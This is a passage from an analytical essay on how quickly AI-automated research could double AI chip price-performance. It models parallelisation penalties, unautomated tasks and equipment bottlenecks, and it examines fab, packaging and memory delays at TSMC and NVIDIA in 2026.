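The low column counts only tasks that an engineer could hand over without checking every result. The high column assumes that companies give agents their private data and written methods, and that the gains in the layout benchmarks carry over to modern processes. The central figure for verification is close to the best DVBench score. The figure for circuit descriptions is well below the benchmark scores because the benchmarks use small problems and mostly ignore area.

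The central estimate is that AI can now do about a quarter of hardware research, with a range of 10 to 45%. The other three quarters still need people, although AI helps them with much of it. For R, this means about 130,000 of the 170,000 researcher-years in a doubling remain human work.

The last column matters more for the first doubling after AI takes over. It shows the share of labour AI could do if it matched people at all work done on a computer, which is about 80%. The two manufacturing rows affect this result most, and plausible changes to them give a range of 70 to 90%. The remaining 20%, about 36,000 researcher-years per doubling, is work such as running test wafers and assembling prototypes.

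Some of that work doesn't need a researcher's training. TSMC already employs about 36,000 technicians, assistant engineers and clerks, and an AI system could tell a technician which wafer to measure and what to change next. If companies reorganised the work this way, the share that only human researchers could do might be much less than a fifth, but the experiments would take as long as before.

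## Converting more workers into faster research

In the 12-day example, ten million AI worker-equivalents joined 200,000 people, which made the research workforce 51 times as large. The 12 days follow only if research then runs 51 times as fast. Let x be the growth of the workforce, and let s be the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster hardware research advances with the AI workers than without them:

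x = (H + N) / H

thinking time per doubling = B / s

Since R equals H × B, dividing the work by all the workers assumes that s = x. Real research speeds up much less than that because researchers duplicate one another's work, some tasks don't speed up at all, and a larger workforce has to share the same equipment. With x = 50, economists' formulas for each of these effects mostly give speed-ups between 3 and 10, which lengthens 12 days of thinking to two to seven months.

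The central estimates of 100,000 people and 750,000 AI worker-equivalents give an x of only 8.5. Reaching 50 would take 4.9 million worker-equivalents, which is towards the top of the plausible range for N.

### Duplicated work

Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling all the inputs to research may not double its output. A company that doubles all the inputs of a factory gets at least twice the output, because it can do the same thing twice. But if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only as far as somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

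The usual formula puts this loss into an exponent, the parallelisation penalty λ:

s = x^λ

At λ = 1, research speeds up in proportion to the workforce. With x = 50, the speed-up is 19 at λ = 0.75, about 7 at λ = 0.5, and about 3 at λ = 0.3. Doubling the speed of research takes four times the workforce at λ = 0.5 and about ten times at λ = 0.3.

The evidence on λ is poor. Bloom and colleagues write that economists have no agreed value, and mention one who considered a λ above 1 because of network effects among researchers. Their baseline of 1 partly reflects how they measure research input, since dividing research spending by wages already discounts less able recruits.

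*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that 100 times the research effort over one year makes research about 30 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.74. It describes this estimate as conservative. It also cites the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to falling ability. The most able people go into research first, so a growing profession takes in weaker recruits. Copies of an AI system don't get weaker as their number rises, so this half of the penalty shouldn't apply to them. On that reasoning, a λ of 0.5 measured on people would become something like 0.75 for an AI workforce.

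But human research workforces grew over decades, and an AI workforce could grow 50-fold in months. The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* accounts for this by lowering the exponent λ as the workforce grows, from 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers to 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. At 0.3, a 50-fold increase in researchers speeds up research only 3.2-fold. These exponents are assumptions, which the essay deliberately makes unfavorable to its own argument that automation would greatly speed up AI research.

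Trammell objects to the formula itself because, with any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers can make research go as fast as you like. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which covers everything that helps people or programs divide and recombine their work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology, limits the speed of research.

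The speed of the first doubling depends mostly on the parallelisation technology available at the start, since there is little time to improve it. Over the long run, what matters is whether that technology can improve as fast as the workforce grows. Trammell expects AI researchers to begin with a large advantage, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Nobody knows how large the advantage will be. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring at what point extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

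There is also a reason why x^λ may be too pessimistic. The penalty comes from the number of researchers working at once, not from their speed. If the same people simply worked twice as fast, they would get in one another's way no more than before. Part of N is speed, because an AI worker runs 168 hours a week instead of 40. A 50-fold workforce is then closer to 12 times as many workers, each 4.2 times as fast. At λ = 0.5 this gives

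s = 4.2 × 12^0.5 ≈ 14.5

which is twice the earlier answer of 7. This adjustment assumes that an agent keeps up with a person while it is running. At the central estimate of 300,000 tokens per hour of skilled work, it would have to write 83 tokens a second. Slower agents lose some or all of the advantage, and no agent gains from working at night if it is waiting for a test wafer.

### Tasks that do not speed up

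Suppose that a share f of the research goes on at its old pace while the rest runs x times as fast. A doubling that used to take one unit of time now takes f for the slow part and (1 − f)/x for the fast part, so

s = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/x)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. In the previous section, about a fifth of hardware research remained physical even if AI matched people at everything done on a computer. With f = 0.2 and x = 50, the speed-up is

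s = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50) ≈ 4.6

More workers barely help after that. As x grows, s approaches 1/f, which is 5, and a 500-fold workforce gives a speed-up of 4.96. Changing f matters much more. The same 50-fold workforce gives a speed-up of 8.5 at f = 0.1 and 3.2 at f = 0.3. In late 2026, AI can probably do only a quarter of hardware research, which limits the speed-up to about 1.3 however many copies run.

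The formula assumes that when AI takes over four fifths of the work, the researchers who used to do it move to the remaining fifth. If nobody moved and every doubling needed the same mix of tasks, the remaining fifth would take as long as before and the doubling would arrive no sooner. A verification engineer can't become a specialist in plasma etching within a few months, so 4.6 is optimistic in this respect.

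In another respect it is pessimistic, because it allows no trade-off between tasks. Sometimes a great deal of cheap design work can make up for a shortage of laboratory work. Economists measure such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, more of one input can partly replace another, but the scarce input still sets a ceiling. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the ceiling for σ below 1, which in the notation used here is

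maximum s = f^(−1/(1 − σ))

The ceiling on the speed-up is 1/f at σ = 0, as in Amdahl's law, and 1/f² at σ = 0.5. For f = 0.2, going from σ = 0 to σ = 0.5 raises the ceiling from 5 to 25 and the speed-up at x = 50 from 4.6 to about 10. Cheaper or more numerous AI workers bring research closer to the ceiling, but only more capable ones, which can take over further tasks, raise it.

A σ of 0.5 is also the best available estimate for a typical field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) reports earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated substitution between team members in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The inputs were complements in every field, and the median corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. Jones also points out that computers can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand,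 but economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate because the other parts of the job still take time.

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. At σ = 0.5, with equipment taking a third of research spending, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before research can speed up tenfold, even if it does those tasks infinitely well.

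Jones's calculation assumes managers can shift the whole budget to whatever is scarce. That is reasonable over a decade but not over the first doubling, when the scarce item may be an EUV machine that takes 18 months to build, so 4.6 is the safer figure. If AI systems keep learning new tasks during the doubling, f falls and the ceiling rises. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. However, their model covers years of growth across several sectors, and a short first doubling leaves little time for f to fall.

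### Scarce equipment

Even a task that AI can do may need a machine that AI can't copy. The research capital used to develop chips includes test wafers, which a fab processes only to try out a new recipe, and pilot lines, which are small production lines that TSMC and its rivals set aside for developing a process. It also includes measurement tools, such as electron microscopes, that show whether the features on a wafer have the right size and shape. Chip designers mainly need computers for simulation. They can add computers within weeks if they have the money, whereas a pilot line needs a clean room and machines from suppliers with long order backlogs.

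The standard way to model this is a production function with two inputs, research labour and research capital. If capital stays at its present level while labour grows x-fold, the speed-up is

s = [α + (1 − α) × x^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α is the share of research spending that initially goes to capital. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks towards zero as workers are added and s approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ).

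For a worked case, take the 75,500 researchers and $33 billion credited to AI chips earlier. At $250,000 each, the researchers cost $19 billion, or 57% of the budget, which leaves 43% for everything else. (Jones puts labour at about two thirds of research spending in general.) Set α to 0.43 and σ to 0.75, so that ρ is −1/3. Then 50^(−1/3) is 0.271, and

s = [0.43 + 0.57 × 0.271]^(−3) ≈ 5.0

Adding workers alone cannot raise the speed-up above 0.43^(−3), or about 12.6. From x = 50, doubling the workforce raises the speed-up only from 5.0 to 5.9, while doubling the equipment instead raises it to 8.2. For TSMC alone, the same cost per researcher gives an α of 0.56, a speed-up of 3.2 at x = 50 and a ceiling below 6.

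The value of σ comes from Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. They estimated how research labour and research capital combined to produce American patent applications between 1968 and 2019 and found an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8. Research capital grew faster than the number of researchers, at 3.4% a year compared with 2.1%, but it was still the scarcer input. They therefore argue that researchers need more and better equipment to find ideas, and dispute the claim that ideas themselves are getting harder to find. If that holds for chips, each doubling is harder than the last partly because it requires more equipment, which AI workers can't supply by thinking.

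The estimate covers the whole American economy, measures output by patents, and derives the capital stock from national investment figures rather than an inventory of instruments. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent estimate for test wafers or pilot lines. The table shows how much the choice of σ matters when α is 0.43.

| σ | Where the value comes from | s at x = 8.5 | s at x = 50 | Ceiling |
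|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Jones's median field (substitution between people) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | Growiec and colleagues, low | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7 |
| 0.75 | Midpoint used above | 2.8 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 0.8 | Growiec and colleagues, high | 2.9 | 5.8 | 29 |
| 1 | No hard bottleneck | 3.4 | 9.3 | None |

With the central workforce, the full range is only 2.0 to 3.4. The ceilings differ enormously, but research would need far more workers than in the central estimate to get near most of them.

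Evidence from AI laboratories, which use computing power as their research capital, points in both directions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the laboratories bought far more of it per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing replace each other easily.

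Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing. As models have grown, the price of an experiment near the size of the latest models has risen faster than salaries. On this measure, their estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and had to assume that each laboratory's research computing was always a third of its training computing.

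Chip research has the same ambiguity. Wafers on an old process are cheap and plentiful, but engineers learn little about defects on a 2-nanometre line from a trial on a 16-nanometre one. If the useful unit is an experiment on the newest process, the second estimate is more relevant for fabs, and the speed-up would be close to the bottom of the table.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

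Optimists about s think that economists' elasticities understate what abundant cognitive labour could do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It concerns AI software, but some of its arguments apply more widely. Most estimates of σ come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a 50-fold change is a long extrapolation. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Human firms may take decades to do that, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

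Forethought also points out that, with α at 0.5, a σ of about 0.7 means that unlimited researchers of unlimited ability could speed up AI software research only about sixfold. It finds any limit below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could save computing by running smaller experiments, stopping failing ones early and thinking harder about which to run. It puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. In the worked case for chips, that range would give a speed-up between 6.4 and 9.3 at x = 50.

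*Slow corporations* reaches a similar view by first considering what happens when a company loses labour. In its example, one company has 4,000 researchers, a year to work and ten million H100 chips. A second has the same total computing but only one week and 800 researchers of median ability. Most people would expect the second company to achieve far less, and the essay's guess is that the first would match it in at most a tenth of its year. A third company has 50 times as many researchers as the first, each working 50 times as fast and as good as the world's best. If losing labour slows research that much, the essay argues, gaining it should speed research up by a similar factor, at least 10 and perhaps 20.

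The weak point is the assumption that cutting an input and increasing it have symmetric effects. The essay gives the example of a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times the water would add little. Its answer is that computing in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without either input becoming an obvious bottleneck. A commenter replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in that way, and Whitfill and Wu's results differ depending on whether they measure total computing or near-frontier experiments. The essay's answer is weaker still for chips. Spending on equipment and researchers in that industry has risen together, so its history doesn't show what happens when only the number of researchers multiplies.

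Researchers who run experiments tend to be more cautious. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, which corresponds to a λ between 0.10 and 0.44. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said their experiments already had to wait for computing power.

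They disagreed about how much it would help to plan experiments better. One suggested that a few experiments account for most of the value, so AI systems with good judgement could run more of those. Another believed that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. A third pointed to fields that need data from the physical world, and said AI thinking might be best used there to design laboratories that give faster feedback.

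The interviews, from March 2024, covered a small and selective sample of five people who knew the interviewers. Evidence since then hasn't settled the matter. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how far slow processes would hold research back, although they think AI software progress could overcome both.

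For chips, much depends on how well simulation predicts what happens on a wafer. Trammell makes the same exception in the factory example, since an accurate enough simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes in parallel. Chip designers already have something close to this in software that checks a circuit's timing before anyone makes it, and the checks get faster with more computers. If half of the research capital in the worked case were simulation computing that grew along with the workforce, the speed-up at x = 50 would rise from 5.0 to about 12.7. Process engineers have simulators too, but they have to calibrate them against measured wafers, and a new material or transistor shape falls outside the range of those measurements. Better thinking could reduce the number of wafers they need, for instance by fitting more test structures onto each one, but it could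 hardly reduce the number to zero.

### Whether copies of one model think alike

A second dispute is about how much additional copies of the same model speed up research. Every copy has the same training and tends to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have moved faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. If a thousand copies independently choose the same promising transistor design, the work of 999 of them is redundant. *Academia x Industry* (2026), which discusses chip research with AI agents, warns that separate research groups also waste effort when they rediscover one another's innovations.

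The reply is that a lack of variety is easier to fix in AI models than in people, because developers can train models on different data or assign each copy a different approach. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human teams, but calls their current lack of variety a severe limitation. Copies are also equally able, which matters if Ekerdt and Wu are right that weaker recruits account for half of the measured penalty.

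Those who expect the problem to last can answer that giving copies different approaches doesn't remove their shared blind spots. Training a separate model for each viewpoint costs money. The first doubling would probably rely on a handful of models from two or three companies, so low variety is the more realistic assumption. Variety may matter more for finding a new device structure than for routine work such as fixing timing errors in a layout, where each copy has different errors to fix.

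### Choosing a value for s

The three corrections overlap, so multiplying the losses together would count the same obstacle more than once. The unautomated fifth of the work is mostly running test wafers and building prototypes, which are also the main uses of scarce equipment. Estimates of λ come from laboratories with limited equipment, so some of the loss attributed to duplicated thinking may come from people waiting for machines.

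One defensible combination uses a mild λ of 0.75 to account only for duplicated ideas, then puts the resulting effective workforce into the equipment formula. At x = 50, the effective workforce rises to 19 times its original size and research speeds up by a factor of 3.7, as shown in the last row of the table.

| Correction | x = 8.5 | x = 50 | x = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 50 | 500 |
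| Duplication, λ = 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 22 |
| Duplication, λ = 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Unautomated tasks, f = 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Scarce equipment, α = 0.43 and σ = 0.75 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Duplication (λ = 0.75) and scarce equipment | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

For a quick estimate, a single exponent, λ, can replace all the corrections. The last row implies a λ of about 0.34 at x = 50, and the row for unautomated tasks implies 0.39. *Slow corporations* gives a best guess of 20 times the speed from 2,500 times the labour, which implies 0.38. A central value of 0.4 is close to all three and gives a speed-up of 2.4 for the central workforce and 4.8 at x = 50. A low value of 0.2 applies if experiments on new processes limit the speed of research. A high value of 0.7 applies only if simulation replaces most of the physical work, and gives a speed-up of 15 at x = 50.

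This shortcut becomes inaccurate for much larger workforces. At x = 500, an exponent of 0.4 gives a speed-up of 12, while the formula for unautomated tasks gives 5 and the formula for scarce equipment gives 8. Beyond 50 times the present workforce, a better estimate of f or of the supply of research equipment is more useful than a better estimate of N.

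## Adding the time that physical steps take

The physical delay, L, is the time from when a research result is finished to when chips that use it go on sale. A larger research workforce does little to shorten it. L is currently about a year for a new chip design on a manufacturing process that TSMC already runs, two to three years for a new process, and up to five years for a result that needs a new fab.

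### From tape-out to the first sale

For a chip design, the delay starts at tape-out. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is the best recent example because the company reported its progress to investors every quarter. NVIDIA had taped out the chip by late August 2025, and TSMC was already making it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*, 2025). Customers received samples six months later, in late February 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, 2026). Production ramped up that spring, and NVIDIA shipped the first racks for revenue in August (*Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, 2026).

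The chip therefore took about 12 months from the fab to the first sale. Sales then grew quickly, and Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

The table divides this year into steps. A tilde marks an assumption.

| Step | Duration | Where the figure comes from |
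|---|---|---|
| Making the masks | ~4 weeks | Assumption |
| First wafers in the fab | 14–20 weeks | Industry figure for advanced processes, 2021 |
| Packaging, first tests and assembly of samples | 6–12 weeks | Rubin's 26 weeks from fab to samples, less the time in the fab |
| Customer tests and corrections before the ramp | 1–3 months | Rubin, from samples to spring 2026 |
| Volume wafers, packaging and delivery | 3–5 months | Rubin, from spring to August 2026 |

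Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. Making them takes heavy computation to correct for the way light blurs fine patterns, followed by the slow physical work of writing the plates. Wang cites a speed-up of 40 to 60 times that NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys reported for some of the calculations, but this doesn't speed up the lithography machines or the rest of the fab.

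Wafers spend a long time in the fab because machines add the layers one after another, and wafers queue for the busiest machines. The 14 to 20 weeks come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which also gave an average of 12 weeks for all chips. Those figures are five years old, and TSMC's fabs are now fuller, so current times may be longer.

Engineers first test whether the new design works, including with real software and at different voltages and temperatures. Later, the factory screens every chip for manufacturing defects, and some chips go through long heat and stress tests. AI can help write the test programs and interpret the results. Wang describes a study of NXP's chips, which go through 41 to 164 tests each. The study proposed dropping 42 to 74% of the tests for some devices. The share of testing time saved could be much smaller, because the remaining tests may be the slow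 ones.

Most of the year is spent on two fab runs, one for samples and one for the chips that customers buy. Each run takes 14 to 20 weeks, so the two take 28 to 40 of the 52 weeks. A company could save one run by ordering volume wafers at tape-out, before anyone has tested a sample, but a design fault could then ruin all of them.

### Faulty first versions

Chips often have faults when they first come back from the fab. Only 14% of projects in the 2024 survey by Siemens EDA, a maker of chip design software, and Wilson Research Group achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough to go into production. The historical figure was about 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and 75% of projects ran behind schedule, up from about two thirds.

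Success has since become even rarer, at 5% in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The survey had 320 participants working on this kind of chip, so 5% is at most 16 people. Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable than the one between 2024 and 2026. The company also sells verification tools, and the participants reported their own results. Many participants worked on processor, GPU and AI accelerator projects, so the result is still relevant to AI chips.

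Harry Foster, who runs the study, does not attribute the decline to any single cause. Chips now contain more processors and depend on more software, which gives them more ways to fail. Engineers have begun using AI in verification during these years, but it hasn't reversed the decline.

Correcting a serious fault means making new masks and repeating fabrication, packaging and testing, which takes 24 to 36 weeks based on the figures above. Many faults take less time to fix. If the change affects only the wiring in the upper layers, the fab can finish wafers that it held back before that stage. Software can also work around some faults. Rubin went from samples to sales in six months, which left little time to repeat the whole process.

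Preventing faults could save more time than speeding up the fab. In Wang's model, the expected delivery time is the time for a first pass plus the probability of each possible rework multiplied by the delay it causes. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of needing a full repeat that takes 30 weeks. The expected delay is 15 weeks, and halving the chance of a repeat saves 7.5 weeks. If the design spends 20 weeks in the fab, a 9% cut in that time, the most optimistic of Wang's scenarios, would save less than two weeks.

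Using AI to verify chip designs is therefore the most promising way to shorten L without robots, although the DVBench results show that verification is currently one of AI's weaker design skills.

Wang's scenarios cover a whole chip project over roughly 2027 to 2031. The table converts the assumed speed-ups into reductions in time.

| Stage | Share of project time today | Conservative | Central | Stretch |
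|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit description | 15% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Verification | 35% | 23% | 50% | 75% |
| Layout and physical checks | 20% | 5% | 20% | 43% |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Testing finished chips | 10% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| Whole project | 100% | 14% | 32% | 50% |

The whole-project row includes 3% of extra time for managing the evidence that a design is correct. Wang made up the shares and speed-ups to show how the parts interact, so they aren't forecasts. With these shares, if AI did all the design work and the first three stages took no time, the project would still last 28 to 33% as long as it does now, so no number of AI designers could make it more than about three and a half times faster.

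### Four ways to reach a doubling

Some research results need only a new set of masks, and others need new factories.

| Route | Gain it has delivered or promises | Capital | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing node | 2.3 times the bit-operations per dollar, H100 to GB300, with some help from packaging | Masks and engineering, no new factory | About 1 year |
| New packaging or memory | Up to 1.9 times the throughput, H100 to H200, with the same peak speed | Billions of dollars for packaging, substrate and memory lines | 1–2 years |
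| New node in existing fabs | Nearly 20% more density and 10–15% more speed, N2 to A14 | New and converted machines | 2–3 years |
| New fabs and lithography machines | More chips, and finer patterns for later nodes | More than $150 million per EUV machine, and over $10 billion per leading-edge fab | 3–5 years |

**A new design on an existing node** is the fastest route because the new chip can take over the wafers its predecessor was using. Forethought likewise notes that factories can often start printing a new design without delay. AI could shorten the mask calculations, the search for faults, the test programs and the adaptation of customers' software. The software step is already short, since NVIDIA says its largest customers brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

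**Packaging and memory** mostly raise delivered performance. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS, places computing chips and memory stacks side by side on a shared base. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC mass-produces bases 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that more than 98% of them work. TSMC plans bases 14 times that exposure area, with up to 20 memory stacks, for 2028.

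A larger package holds more silicon, but the buyer pays for that silicon, so bit-operations per dollar need not rise. Better yield can't help much either when fewer than 2% of packages fail. Better packaging would therefore add little to the first doubling as measured here, though AI researchers running on the chips would benefit from the extra memory. AI can simulate how a large package heats up and bends, but somebody has to install the equipment that makes it.

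**A new node** now improves chips less than it used to. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the A14 process would fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area than the current N2 and run 10 to 15% faster at the same power. The best figures multiply to 1.2 × 1.15 = 1.38, or just under half a doubling, before allowing for higher wafer prices. N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025, and A14 should follow in 2028.

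New nodes are also expensive at first. TSMC introduced its 3-nanometre process in late 2022 and expected it to reach the company's average profit margin only in the second half of 2026.

A new manufacturing process can be ready a year or more before an AI chip uses it. TSMC's A16 process, which delivers power through the back of the wafer, should be ready for production in the second half of 2026, according to 周. NVIDIA plans to use it in Feynman, a platform due in 2028, according to World Journal's *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量* (2026). AI could shorten this gap by finishing the chip design by the time the process is ready. It could also analyse trial wafers and choose the next experiments, but the wafers would still have to go through the fab.

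**New fabs** take longest. SemiWiki reported that Wei told analysts that building one takes two to three years, with "no shortcuts", and that another one to two years follow. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but volume production will start only in the third quarter of 2027, so installing and adjusting the machines takes at least 15 months.

A new generation of lithography machines has a similar delay, since ASML has to build the machines, TSMC has to install them, and engineers have to develop a process that uses them. Even without robots, AI could help with permits, schedules and installation order. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that AI could also direct human workers through phones with cameras, and guesses that better direction and more workers could raise physical output about tenfold. No factory has tested this, and skilled installers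 for chip machines would remain scarce for some time.

### What was scarce in 2026

Chip factories were already struggling to meet demand in 2026, before AI had sped up hardware research much. TSMC shipped 4.48 million wafers in the third quarter, about 10% more than in the second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes made up a fairly small share of those wafers but 41% of revenue.

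In April, Wei called supply "very tight". TSMC was converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production and adding 3-nanometre fabs, although it doesn't normally expand a node that has reached its planned capacity. New fabs in Tainan and Arizona should start volume production in 2027, followed by another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高* (2026). The report also says 2-nanometre capacity will more than double in 2027.

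TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) puts its 2026 capital spending at $60 to $64 billion, and analysts' forecasts for 2027 range from $75 to $90 billion. The 2026 budget is about $3 billion per fab. This understates the full cost of a fab, because construction takes several years and the machines, which cost the most, arrive near the end.

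Those fabs need EUV machines, and ASML delivers only a few dozen a year. Since each machine takes 18 months to build, a sudden rise in orders would do little to increase the number installed over the following year.

Packaging capacity is also short. TSMC expands CoWoS capacity greatly every year, but Wei said in October that it still couldn't fully meet demand. NVIDIA is paying other firms to add capacity. It has agreed to spend almost $3 billion with Amkor and billions more at SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, will increase its capacity for NVIDIA more than 3.5-fold. NVIDIA (2026) says the new substrate capacity will be at existing factories, which should avoid the wait for a new building.

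High-bandwidth memory may be the tightest constraint on the newest chips. World Journal reports, from industry sources, that a shortage of the HBM4 memory in Rubin has delayed its volume ramp from late 2026 to the first half of 2027. NVIDIA says its plans are on track, and $20 billion of sales in one quarter does not suggest a failed launch. Both accounts can be true because Rubin systems are so expensive. Tom's Hardware estimated that $20 billion would buy only 183,500 to 286,100 GPUs if NVIDIA sold them all in full racks.

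NVIDIA's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. These contracts secure memory for NVIDIA's future chips and leave less for a newcomer whose AI systems had designed a better chip. The first doubling will therefore probably come from a company that already has supply contracts.

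The shortages matter less for a design that uses the same process, packaging and memory as the chip it replaces. It needs no extra capacity, but it also gets no extra memory bandwidth, so its peak bit-operations per dollar could double while its speed at running AI agents rose much less. A designer who wanted to double both would have to wait for memory makers to supply more bandwidth.

### Why a better chip may not be a cheaper one

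A shortage also affects price. Suppose NVIDIA releases a chip that is twice as fast as the last one and costs the same to make. If manufacturing capacity is plentiful, competition and the wish to sell more chips push the price down towards its old level, and a dollar buys twice as much computation. If capacity is short, NVIDIA can sell every chip it makes at a much higher price.

Rents indicate how much more a seller could charge for a faster chip. If rent per unit of computation stays the same, a chip with twice the useful speed of an H100 earns $2.80 an hour instead of $1.40, so a cloud company would pay about twice as much for it and get no more computation per dollar than before. If the seller still spent $30 making each chip but raised the price from $100 to $200, its gross margin would rise from 70% to 85%.

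Faster chips also add to the supply of computation, which pushes rents down. But demand can grow faster than supply, as it did in early 2026, when rents rose even though chip sales were growing rapidly.

The definition of a doubling used here holds the seller's margin fixed, so a higher margin at NVIDIA would delay only the benefit to buyers, including AI companies that want to run more AI researchers. NVIDIA's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, only slightly above the 73.4% of a year earlier, so if the shortage is affecting prices, most of the effect must be showing up elsewhere.

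Higher prices for wafers and memory are a bigger problem for the estimate, because they raise the seller's costs. Suppose the cost of the parts in the $100 chip rises from $30 to $40. At the same 70% margin, the price becomes $133. A chip with twice the speed then offers only 1.5 times the computation per dollar, or about 0.6 of a doubling, and better research would have to make up the rest. TSMC's gross margin rose from 62.3% to 66.2% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. TSMC attributed this to lower costs, fuller fabs and exchange rates, and full fabs are one result of the shortage.

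### Whether AI could shorten the delays

Forethought ranks the delays in AI progress by length. Training a new AI model takes about three months, and improving an existing model takes less time. Better chip technology takes many months to reach customers because fabs have to adopt it and then print the chips. Increasing chip production takes years because it requires new fabs. Among improvements to chip technology, a new design from NVIDIA arrives much sooner than a better machine from ASML, and basic materials science can take even longer.

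The evidence from 2026 fits this ranking. For the future, Forethought expects AI to automate the work with the shortest delays first, and the resulting AI systems to then find ways to shorten the longer delays, for example with new techniques for building factories. In its fastest scenario, software progress alone raises AI capabilities enormously within months, early enough to cut the delays in chip technology before research on that technology speeds up. Forethought also argues that progress need not slow to the pace of the slowest step, since chip design contributes far more than basic materials science.

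This second argument works well for the first doubling, because a doubling doesn't have to wait for a new node or a new fab, as the step from the H100 to the GB300 showed. The argument becomes weaker as design gains run out and more of the improvement has to come from manufacturing.

The claim that AI will shorten the delays is harder to apply to the first doubling, because engineers have to try a faster manufacturing method on wafers, check that it doesn't lower the yield and install it in a working fab before it speeds anything up. By then, the first improved chips may already be on sale. Fabs could shorten the wait sooner by letting urgent wafers skip the queues, which needs no new technology but delays other customers' chips.

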